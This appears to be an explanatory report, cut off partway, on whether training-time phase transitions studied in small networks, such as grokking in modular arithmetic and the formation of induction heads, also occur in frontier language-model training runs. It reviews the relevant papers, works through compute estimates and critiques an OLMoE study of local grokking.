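# Do phase transitions found in small models carry over to frontier training runs?

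## What does it mean for a small-model finding to transfer to a frontier training run?

A phase transition in training is a change in what a neural network can do, or in how it does it, that takes up only a small part of the training run. The term comes from physics, and neural network researchers use it loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, applies it to any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, whether or not the shift is discontinuous. The best-understood cases come from tiny networks that learn a single task and from small language models. Frontier runs, which produce the most capable models, use thousands of times more computation and text of every kind, and their average progress is smooth. Researchers don't yet know how much of what they have learned from small models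 holds for frontier runs.

Whether phase transitions carry over to frontier training runs matters for forecasting dangerous capabilities. A developer who worries that a model might learn to help build a biological weapon can test it at intervals during training and extrapolate, which works if the ability grows steadily between tests. If the ability can appear within a short stretch of training, tests on intermediate versions give limited assurance about the final model, as Barez and colleagues point out. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the same worry as one reason for studying a single transition closely. In some toy networks, an internal measurement changes well before the behaviour does, so such measurements could give early warning. But a safety team that relied on one in a run where it did not work might be worse off than a team with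 no measurement, because it would take a flat reading as reassurance.

### The parts of a training run

A language model is a network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. At each training step, the model predicts every next token in a batch of text, and the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. The loss measures the error on each token as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The aggregate loss, which people usually plot, is the average over all tokens. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training,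 so a series of checkpoints lets researchers test the model as it was at each of those points.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which components called attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes how relevant every earlier token is and copies information mainly from the most relevant ones. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models released with their data, code and checkpoints, describes a 32-billion-parameter model with 64 layers of 64 heads each, or 4,096 heads in all.

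This report often refers to two small-scale transitions. One is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, performs near chance on unseen examples for a long time, and then improves sharply on them. The standard case is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Marie Curie", the head makes the model more likely to predict "Curie" the next time it sees "Marie". Olsson and colleagues found that such heads form in a short window early in training, when the model also abruptly gets better at using a long context and the loss shows a small bump.

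An ability can appear abruptly along the training axis, as a single run progresses, or along the scale axis, between finished models of different size or compute. The two are easy to confuse. The K2 Team trained models of 3.7, 7 and 32 billion parameters on the same 22 trillion tokens, and its release lets readers follow the 32-billion model from checkpoint to checkpoint or compare the three finished models. If the finished 32-billion model had an ability that the finished 7-billion model lacked, that would count as a jump along the scale axis, even though the larger model may have acquired the ability gradually over trillions of tokens. Someone watching a run in progress needs to know whether the change is abrupt along the training axis.

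### Five claims inside one word

"This finding transfers to frontier runs" can mean any of the following:

1. The transition occurs in large models too.
2. The same internal mechanism causes it.
3. It comes at a time that small-scale results predict.
4. It leaves a mark that somebody watching the run could see.
5. The signal that preceded it at small scale still precedes it.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the next. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and reported the jump in language models of every size, provided they had more than one layer. They also presented evidence that induction heads account for most of the gain from context. They graded this evidence as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational in large ones. Their experiments therefore support the claim that the jump occurs across sizes much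 better than the claim that it has the same cause in each.

Predicting when a transition will occur requires choosing a unit of time. Barez and colleagues put the induction-head window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models of the 2022 study. Each step of the 32-billion-parameter run in *K2-Horizon* processes about 19.9 million tokens, so the same window would run from about step 125 to step 250, out of 1.1 million. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, would still be near the start of its 3,000-step rise to its peak. But tokens may be the wrong unit. The K2 Team's smallest model uses smaller batches and needs 2.4 times as many steps to process the same amount of text, so the two runs would line up differently depending on whether a transition occurs after a fixed number of steps or a fixed number of tokens. This hardly matters when studying one small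 model, but it could change a forecast for a new run.

The same figures affect whether anyone would see the change. The K2 Team writes a checkpoint about every 250 steps, or 5 billion tokens, and keeps a long-term copy usually every 5,000 steps, or 100 billion tokens. If induction heads formed at the token count seen in the small models, they would already be fully formed in the first checkpoint. Barez and colleagues write that most transitions are also too small to detect in the loss curve. The usual explanation is that the loss averages over many abrupt changes that happen at different times, so the curve looks smooth. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue this for groups of examples in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, and *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) argues it for single tokens.

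The claim about warning signals often depends on the claim about mechanism. Researchers typically build a progress measure (a quantity that moves steadily before behaviour changes) by working out the finished network's mechanism and then computing how far it had formed at each earlier checkpoint. During a frontier run there is no finished network to study, so the measure would have to come from a smaller model, and it would carry over only if the larger model develops the same mechanism. A general-purpose measurement, tied to no particular mechanism, avoids this requirement but has to be validated some other way. Either kind also needs a lead time longer than the gap between checkpoints plus the time it takes to analyse one. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the demonstrations so far are retrospective, meaning that researchers knew the transition had happened and went back to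 look for its precursor.

### What toy runs leave out

A toy experiment on grokking trains a model on one task under fixed conditions, repeating the same examples many times. Barez and colleagues note that this differs from language-model pretraining in dataset size, the number of passes over the data and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), among other things. They conclude that no study has yet shown that quantitative results from such experiments transfer directly to pretraining. *K2-Horizon* documents a modern language-model training pipeline fairly completely, from the first step to the released model, though at a fraction of frontier compute.

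The obvious difference between small models and frontier models is size, which can affect how abrupt a transition is. A two-layer network has few places where an induction head can form. In a network with thousands of heads, several may form at different times, spreading what would have been a single event over a longer part of training.

A frontier model is typically trained on nearly every document only once, which leaves little room for the long delay in grokking between fitting the training examples and handling new ones. But about 10 trillion of the K2 Team's pretraining tokens are synthetic, and some of its datasets consist partly of rewrites, so a model can be trained on much the same content in several wordings. Developers may also return to repeating documents. Vladimir Nesov, in the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, expects them to run short of fresh text from 2027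 and to make about four passes over their data by 2031. This is one person's projection, but it is a reason not to assume that frontier runs will always be single-pass.

The data also cover many domains, so a single training step updates the same weights on web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. A grokking network learns one task, and the whole curve shows its progress on that task. In a mixed run, thousands of skills overlap, and each is relevant to only a small share of the tokens.

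Training conditions also change during a frontier run. The K2 Team trained its largest model, with 375 billion parameters, on 7 trillion tokens, then changed the data mixture and trained on 8 trillion more, raising the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps at the switch. The next stage, mid-training, used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more selected data, cut the learning rate to a tenth of its peak and lengthened the context window from 8,000 tokens to about half a million. An ability that appears sharply at one of these changes may do so only because of the training schedule. The team also ran a monitor that restarts a run or rolls it back when the loss behaves abnormally. A bump in the loss curve that might point to a transition in a small model therefore has several more ordinary explanations in a large one.

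Frontier training continues after the model has finished training to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the outcomes, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Aggregate loss on text does not measure progress at this stage. For its 375-billion-parameter model, the K2 Team trained five separate specialists this way, in fields such as search and tool use, and then merged their weights into one model. The merge took a few minutes and kept most of each specialist's gains. The merged model acquired those skills without any further training steps, a kind of abrupt change that the small-scale theories do not describe.

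Finally, independent researchers can test almost nothing about how a closed frontier model changed during training, because they have only the finished system and whatever the company chooses to tell them. They can still compare finished models at different scales. Some open projects do release intermediate checkpoints. The K2 Team released 380, and *Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss-trained pair of open models, came with them too. But its successor report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), calls fully open models "increasingly rare" and concedes that they trail their peers in capability.

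### The gap in compute

A simple rule puts a number on the distance. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights costs about twice as much again. Pretraining therefore takes roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. For an open model with 12 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, that is 6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹), or about 2.2 × 10²². For the 70-billion-parameter model in *Apertus*, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, close to the developers' more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴. Some models use only part of the network for each token, and only the parameters in use count toward the total. A model with more parameters can therefore take fewer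 operations to train. The K2 Team's 375-billion-parameter model, which uses about 24 billion parameters per token, took half as many operations as its 32-billion-parameter one.

Only estimates are available for the compute used in frontier training runs. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks computing trends, still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 23,000 times the compute of the 12-billion-parameter model. The ratio for the newest models is probably higher, because the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. Nesov guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for a closed 2026 model, "probably Mythos 5", Anthropic's system. A comment under another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, apparently by the same writer,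 bases such an estimate on 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their rated speed. This is an inference from hardware, and the company has not disclosed a figure.

| Run | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Operations | Multiple of the 12-billion run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open 12-billion model | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²² | 1 |
| K2-Horizon, 375-billion model | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | about 100 |
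| K2-Horizon, 32-billion model | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | about 200 |
| Apertus, 70-billion model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | about 310 |
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | – | – | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 23,000 |
| Mythos 5 (Nesov's guess) | – | – | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | about 60,000 |

Counting in factors of ten, open runs with public checkpoints thus cover a little over half of the distance from the 12-billion-parameter model to the frontier. The remaining gap from the Apertus run is a factor of about 75 to Grok 4 and perhaps 190 to the newest closed models. Outsiders have no checkpoints to examine in that range.

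## Does grokking happen in large-scale pretraining?

Grokking in its original sense, a long delay between fitting the training examples and doing well on unseen ones, probably does not happen to a large language model as a whole. Ordinary pretraining lacks most of the conditions that cause this delay in small networks. One study of a 7-billion-parameter model reports something similar in separate parts of the training data, but much of that pattern could come from how the study sorts its examples.

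### The arithmetic experiments

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in the blanks of operation tables, which are like school multiplication tables. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the training equations. The best-known run used division modulo 97 and trained on a random half of the table, or 4,656 equations. The network got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps, but it improved very little on the other half for 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to reach the same accuracy there. At 512 equations per step, a million steps is about 110,000 passes over the training set.

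The long delay depended on scarce data. For one operation, the composition of permutations of five objects, the network needed at least about a quarter of the table to generalize. Near that minimum, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. When Power and colleagues supplied a larger share of the table, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose closer together in time. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network did not generalize within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

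Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network during the plateau. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Every training step used the whole training set. The network memorized these pairs quickly and generalized after around 10,000 passes.

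The finished network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. It assigns each number a an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. With k = 1, the number 113 would be one full turn, so adding the angles for 100 and 20 gives slightly more than a turn and ends at the angle for 7, which is the right answer. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with the identities taught in trigonometry, for example

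cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

For every possible answer c, the output layer then computes

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. A single value of k would leave some wrong answers with scores above 0.99. The network therefore adds up the results for five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and the five waves reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. When Nanda and colleagues deleted these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Deleting all the others improved performance slightly.

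Knowing the mechanism let them define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss after deleting every frequency except the five, and it measures how well the circular mechanism would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss after deleting only the five. It measures how well the network does without the mechanism, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the mechanism. Both measures changed steadily while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. Computing either one requires the list of five frequencies, which the researchers read off the finished network. Others have looked for an easier sign to compute in oscillations of the early loss.

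Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. During memorization, the network fits the training pairs without the circular mechanism. During circuit formation, the mechanism grows but barely affects behaviour on unseen pairs. During cleanup, weight decay removes the memorizing weights, and accuracy on unseen pairs rises sharply only then. The jump in accuracy therefore comes after the network has learned the general method.

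### What produces the delay

Barez and colleagues describe an explanation by Varma and colleagues (2023), who treat grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. Weight decay favours whichever circuit gets the same results with smaller weights. The memorizing circuit needs larger weights with every additional example, while the generalizing circuit needs the same weights however many examples it covers. Above some amount of data, the generalizing circuit needs smaller weights than the memorizing one, and weight decay slowly shifts the network towards it. Varma and colleagues used this explanation to predict two effects that nobody had reported, and experiments confirmed both. In ungrokking, a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when its training continues on too little data. In semi-grokking, a network trained on an amount of data near the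 threshold ends up generalizing only partly.

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, turn the role of weight decay into a rough formula. Once the training loss is close to zero, it hardly moves the weights any more, and weight decay shrinks their overall size exponentially from a starting value w₀. Generalization arrives when they reach the size w* of the general solution:

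t ≈ ln(w₀ / w*) / γ,

where γ is the rate of decay. Large starting weights and weak decay both make the wait longer. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had already shown that the delay can go either way. They induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and they eliminated it on arithmetic, in both cases by controlling the size of the weights. So grokking isn't peculiar to arithmetic, but the long plateau isn't an inevitable part of learning arithmetic either.

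Weight decay does not explain every case of grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularization (pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay), but the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which generalization can be delayed even without weight decay. The delay depends on the starting weights, the strength of the useful pattern and the number of examples relative to the number of input dimensions. Even after the model has nearly learned the useful pattern, leftovers from fitting irrelevant features can hold down its accuracy on new examples. Similar-looking curves can therefore have different causes, so a grokking-shaped curve in a large model is not enough to identify its cause.

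A network needs a minimum amount of data to generalize because the training examples have to determine the structure of the task. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues) shows this for ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9. The network gives each number a position and computes the answer from the sum of two positions. If the training set contains two sums with the same answer, such as 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, fitting both pushes the network to make those two position sums equal. With enough equations of this kind, the only arrangement that satisfies them all is an evenly spaced line, which also lets the network get the unseen sums right. The chance that a random training set has enough of these equations rises sharply when it contains about 40% of all sums. Just above that threshold, the network learns the line slowly, and it learns faster with more data.

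Zhu and colleagues use the term critical data size for the smallest training set that allows generalization. In their modular-addition runs, a network at the critical size memorized within 500 steps and generalized at about step 3,500. A network with considerably more data did both at around step 500, and one with considerably less never generalized.

Zhu and colleagues found the same three regimes on text. They trained a one-layer transformer to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and to get grokking they had to multiply the starting weights by ten and use weak weight decay. The network then stayed at chance on unseen reviews for about 350,000 steps before jumping to 87% accuracy. For Yelp reviews they also had to discard 90% of the data, because with more data the network learned to classify seen and unseen reviews at the same time. On both datasets, the change from slow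 to fast generalization with growing data was more gradual than in arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that grokking exists in large language models but is hidden by abundant data and better training methods. Their experiments fit that idea and the simpler view that enough data eliminates grokking equally well.

### Enlarging the toy

Larger networks can memorize more, so they might grok later or not at all. Zhu and colleagues found that the critical data size rises with model size. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained models on all single-digit additions and subtractions except the four that combine 5 and 7. Their smallest network, with 1,460 parameters, answered the four missing cases correctly in all 40 attempts. A model with 10.63 million parameters got none right. They then trained the larger model for 1.5 million steps, about 24 hours, to see whether it would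 grok, but it still got none right.

This result counts against the hope that longer training always leads to generalization, but it is weak evidence about large models in general. It comes from a single run with four test questions and 196 training expressions, which may be far below the critical size for a network this large. Weight decay also had little effect at these settings. In its usual form, weight decay shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. Here that fraction was about one ten-millionth, so decay alone would have reduced the weights by about 14% over 1.5 million steps. In the network of Nanda and colleagues it was one thousandth, enough to shrink an unused weight to practically nothing over 10,000 steps.

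In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) enlarged the task instead of the network to test whether grokking is a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Every change in a finite system is somewhat gradual, so physicists compare systems of increasing size. At a true transition, the change keeps getting sharper as the system grows, while at a smooth crossover the sharpening stops. The task was addition modulo p, with the network kept fixed and p used as the system size. For 13 primes from 53 to 251, they trained networks on ten different shares of the addition table, with 50 random starts each, and a finer follow-up went up to p = 397.

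At the end of each run, they measured how strongly the network's internal activity was concentrated in a few directions. The measure m is the logarithm of the variance in the five strongest directions divided by the variance in all the rest, computed on equations outside the training set. From the 50 runs in each condition they computed

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets denote averages. If there is a true transition, the curves of U for different p should cross at roughly the same share of the table. They did, near 39% in the main experiment and 42% in the follow-up. The spread of m between random starts should also peak near the transition, with a peak that keeps growing with p. Growth fitted the data much better than levelling off, by 16.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, where a difference of 10 is already substantial.

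The evidence therefore favours a real transition for this task, though Bi and colleagues acknowledge limits. They tested growth against one simple alternative, over a less than tenfold range of p and with one architecture. They could not determine whether the transition is continuous or involves a jump between two coexisting states. The critical share also depends on the set-up, since Nanda and colleagues' network generalized after training on 30% of the table.

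Even a conclusive result would not answer the question about frontier runs. Bi and colleagues vary the share of the table used for training and compare the finished networks. They show that networks on either side of a data threshold end up in different states. This comparison doesn't measure how suddenly any one network changed during training, which is what concerns a team watching a run.

### When the model sees each text once

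Single-pass training removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking. At each step the model predicts a batch of text before it learns from it, so if the text is new, the training loss equals, on average, the loss on held-out text from the same sources. Memorizing can lower the loss on old documents, but the training curve doesn't show this because the model never returns to them. In the arithmetic experiments, the model saw the same examples tens of thousands of times, so memorizing them lowered the training loss. Even the four passes that Nesov projects for 2031 are far fewer.

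Something like grokking could still occur in large-scale pretraining. Some content recurs through duplicate pages, popular quotations and synthetic rewrites, so a model might memorize a frequently repeated passage long before it learns the pattern behind it. A model could also recall common cases of a skill early and acquire a general method much later. In arithmetic, for example, "7 + 5 = 12" appears on the web countless times, while most sums of five-digit numbers never appear. Testing the model only on rare cases would then show something like grokking, even though the model never ran out of new training data.

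Slow growth of a circuit beneath unchanged behaviour might also happen in large-scale pretraining, since it doesn't obviously require repeated data. Performance on new training text and on test questions would then jump at the same time. This would be a phase transition but not grokking, and a progress measure could still track the circuit's growth before the jump. Grokking itself is more likely in reinforcement learning, which can reuse a limited pool of tasks many times.

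### The OLMoE study

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters that went through its training text about once. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which means each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Li and colleagues took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and studied four domains: mathematics, code, commonsense questions and organic chemistry. For each domain, they report using 10,000 samples of the original training text and 10,000 test samples from a standard benchmark.

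They counted a training sample as memorized from the first checkpoint at which its average loss fell below a threshold ε and afterwards stayed within δ = 0.05 of its final value. They chose ε separately for each domain so that 20 to 25% of the samples qualified before the last checkpoint. Before measuring generalization, they briefly fine-tuned every checkpoint on question-and-answer data, because the raw checkpoints follow instructions poorly. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

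The study found no global grokking. The model memorized samples at different times throughout training, and there was no single later point when it began answering most test questions correctly. Benchmark scores in each domain fluctuated at first and rose steadily only after the model had memorized a certain amount of text from that domain. Mathematics and code required more memorized text than the other two domains.

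The case for grokking comes from comparing smaller groups of training samples and test questions. Li and colleagues grouped the training samples by the checkpoint at which the model memorized them, and the test questions by the checkpoint from which it answered them reliably. They used a model that turns text into vectors to measure how similar the groups were, then used an algorithm to match each training group to a different test group to maximize total similarity. In the four pairs they show, all from mathematics, the loss on the training group flattens, and accuracy on the matching test group rises sharply some time later. The delay is longer for groups that the model memorized later. They call this pattern local grokking.

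They then looked for an internal change that might explain the delay, using two measures of how OLMoE routes its inputs:

- Pathway distance compares two inputs. For each layer one lists the experts with the largest routing weights, until together they account for 70% of the total. The distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one input's list into the other's.
- Pathway consistency follows a single input through the network. Each expert has a vector that the router uses to choose it, and one averages these vectors by routing weight at each layer and measures how well the averages of neighbouring layers line up.

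Pathway distance was low early in training, when nearly all inputs took the same route, and rose as the model began to treat them differently. Within a domain, it fell again after the samples met the memorization criterion, most clearly in the early layers. Between mathematics and code there was no such trend, so the fall doesn't simply reflect a change that affects all routing. Li and colleagues interpret it as a shift from separate treatment of each text to shared methods for related ones. Both measures tracked benchmark accuracy much more closely than the loss did:

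| Domain | Pathway distance | Pathway consistency | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.95 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Code | −0.93 | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.55 |
| Commonsense | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.64 | −0.58 |
| Organic chemistry | −0.93 | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.33 |

The figures are correlations with accuracy across checkpoints, where 1 and −1 mean a perfect straight-line relation. If these correlations held up on other models, the measures would be attractive for monitoring, because computing them requires only training text and a record of which experts the model uses.

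### Problems with the claim

"Memorized" means something much weaker here than in the arithmetic experiments. For the chemistry texts, Li and colleagues tried thresholds ε between 1.5 and 2.0 to check that their choice did not matter. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of 22% for the correct next token, and a loss of 2.0 to about 14%. A model can reach such values on a text through general knowledge of English and chemistry. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a sample may settle before the model has ever trained on it, and that earlier work might have called this generalization. The delay they report between memorizing and generalizing could thus be a delay between two kinds of generalization, from predicting text in a subject to answering questions about it. If so, there is no reason to expect it to share a mechanism with grokking.

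Sorting the examples also builds the expected shape into the curves. If a group contains only questions that became reliably correct at checkpoint seven, its average accuracy has to jump there, even if the model's overall benchmark score rose smoothly. Sorting also produces the flat loss, since every sample in a training group had to stay within 0.05 of its final loss from a given checkpoint onwards. Only the order of the two changes and the length of the delay between them could come out differently, and these depend on how the algorithm matches the groups. The algorithm returns the best available matching even when all the groups in a domain resemble one another about equally. Comparing the delay for every pair with the delays from random matching would be a useful check.

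Ten checkpoints are too few to tell whether a change is abrupt. OLMoE trained on about 5 trillion tokens, so neighbouring checkpoints are roughly half a trillion tokens apart. In small models, induction heads form over a window about 1/200 as long as that gap.

The correlations use even fewer points, because they cover only the checkpoints after accuracy in a domain begins its sustained rise. The study's main table does not include the number of checkpoints, but one can estimate it from the rank correlations, which compare only the order of the checkpoints. In mathematics both measures have a rank correlation of size 0.9487, which is exactly the value for four checkpoints in perfect order except for one tie. The figures for the other domains are also consistent with four to six checkpoints. With so few points, almost anything that drifts in one direction while accuracy rises will correlate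 strongly with it, including the number of training steps completed. In chemistry the ordinary training loss also has a correlation of size 0.9487, but its sign would mean that accuracy improves as the loss gets worse.

The published formula for pathway consistency subtracts the similarity between layers from one, so higher values mean more erratic routing, as the accompanying text confirms. Yet the table shows a strong positive correlation between this measure and accuracy, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that smoother routing goes with better performance. Presumably a sign changed somewhere between the formula and the table. Li and colleagues also derive a bound on the error of a one-layer mixture-of-experts model, which is tighter when routing is simpler. The proof assumes that the router stays fixed throughout training, so it cannot explain the effect of routing that changes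 during training.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model before each test, which makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produces the pattern. They also point out that Li and colleagues define grokking by the training loss, without a validation split (held-out examples of the same kind as the training data). Li and colleagues partly answer the fine-tuning objection by repeating their analysis on a mixture-of-experts model with 55 million parameters, trained on about 25 billion tokens and tested without fine-tuning. The routing measures behaved the same way. No independent replication on a model of OLMoE's size seems to have appeared.

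Overall benchmark scores from other researchers show no late jump. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) reports OLMoE's results at ten checkpoints from 0.5 to 5 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, accuracy rose at every checkpoint, from 27.2 to 50.1%. The biggest gain, about 9 points, came early, between 1 and 1.5 trillion tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy never exceeded 6.4%. Sudden changes on groups of questions could still cancel out in the average, but these scores make it unlikely that OLMoE went through anything like the long plateau and late jump of the arithmetic networks.

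### A cleaner test on grammar

Muckatira and colleagues set out to compare seen and unseen examples of the same task, a comparison the OLMoE study lacks. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They tested the models on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence contains a grammatical error, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. They extracted the words that determine which sentence is correct, in this example "this sketch" and "this sketches", and searched the training text for them. They classified pairs with an exact match as exposed and the rest as unexposed.

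Six of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs met the conditions for the test, including that the model learn the rule neither immediately nor too late. In five of the six, the main model, with 60 million parameters, reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before it did on unexposed ones, depending on the rule and the random start. This lag did not appear when the pairs were divided at random into groups of the same sizes. The two other model sizes generally showed the same order.

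A lag of a few hundred steps is far smaller than the thousandfold delay in the arithmetic experiments, and Muckatira and colleagues call their result an analogue of grokking. Word frequency could also explain the result more simply, because phrases that occur word for word in a sample of web text tend to consist of common words, which a model learns sooner. The random division controls for the size of the groups but not for how common their words are. Also, a pair counted as exposed if its phrase occurred anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had begun to get the pair right. Muckatira and colleagues cite evidence that word frequency has only a small effect on grammar tests in fully trained models, but this is weak evidence about the first 2,000 steps.

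Researchers could separate the two explanations by choosing phrases at random and removing them from the training text. If the model still learned the remaining phrases first, exposure itself would be the cause. The same design would work for a larger model and for skills other than grammar, but it requires control over the training data from the start, so nobody can apply it to checkpoints that open projects have already released.

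## Do induction heads form abruptly in larger models?

Induction heads form early and quickly in language models of up to 13 billion parameters, and their timing seems to depend little on model size. No other transition found in small models has better evidence of carrying over to larger ones. Researchers first became interested in these heads because they seemed to account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context, but that claim has held up less well in larger models.

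### A circuit of two heads

Take the token sequence A B C A B. The last two tokens repeat the first two, so C is a good guess for the next one. Two attention heads in different layers produce this guess together:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position that holds C now also carries the information that B came before it.
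2. The induction head, in a later layer, starts from the last position, which holds the second B. It compares B with the previous-token information at every earlier position. The position of C matches, so the head attends to it.
3. The induction head copies what it finds there, which raises the probability of C.

The second head needs the output of the first, so an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form this circuit. The rule works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

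Reading such a circuit from the weights is hard in a large model. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on a string of random tokens repeated once. It must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and it must make that token more likely. The prefix-matching score measures the attention part. For a string of n random tokens followed by its copy, it is

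score = (1/n) × Σ a(i, i − n + 1), summed over the positions i of the second copy,

where a(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head gives to position j when it processes position i. The current token last appeared n positions earlier, so the token after that is at i − n + 1. A perfect induction head scores 1. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of the language does not help.

The in-context learning score is the whole model's loss on the 500th token of an ordinary text minus its loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra context.

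### The 2022 experiments

The 34 models fell into four series. Two contained small transformers with one to six layers, with and without MLP blocks (the parts of an ordinary transformer that process each position separately). The third contained six ordinary transformers with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and the fourth tested a change to the architecture. In the models with more than one layer, the gain from context grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared in the same window, between 1 and 3 billion tokens into training for the small models and between 2.5 and 5 billion for the large ones. For the large models, this was perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training.

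The score then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training in both the two-layer models and the 13-billion-parameter model. Larger models predict every token better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. Because the score is the difference between two later positions, that advantage cancels out.

The bump in the loss is a short stretch in which the loss falls faster than just before or after. Everywhere else, the loss falls more and more slowly. To see what changed during the bump, Olsson and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The model became much better at predicting the last token of "Dursleys", a name that recurs. It became worse at predicting the first "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Learning more English would be unlikely to make the model worse at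 predicting "Potter", so this error suggests that it had begun copying from earlier text.

It is less certain how sharp the change was in the larger models. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 snapshots of each small model, 50 steps apart, but only 14 or 15 of each model in the large series, at step numbers that doubled each time. One snapshot fell at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later, so a window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is about as wide as the gap between two snapshots. The measurements place the change early in the 13-billion-parameter run, but they cannot show that it was as abrupt as in a two-layer model.

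A model's behaviour can also change sharply without a sharp change in any one head. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024) in which many heads gradually became induction-like. Their contributions were largely additive, and together they produced the sudden improvement. If the same happens in a large network, monitoring single heads would show only gradual change.

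### Causal evidence in small models, correlation in large ones

Induction heads and in-context learning might develop together because they share a cause. At this point in training, the model might be learning to combine its layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms that use context possible. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility, and two of their experiments test the link between induction heads and in-context learning more directly.

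The first changed the architecture. Each position has a key, a vector that a head compares with the current token to set how much attention the position gets. In the "smeared key" models, the key of position j is a blend of its own key and its predecessor's:

new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1).

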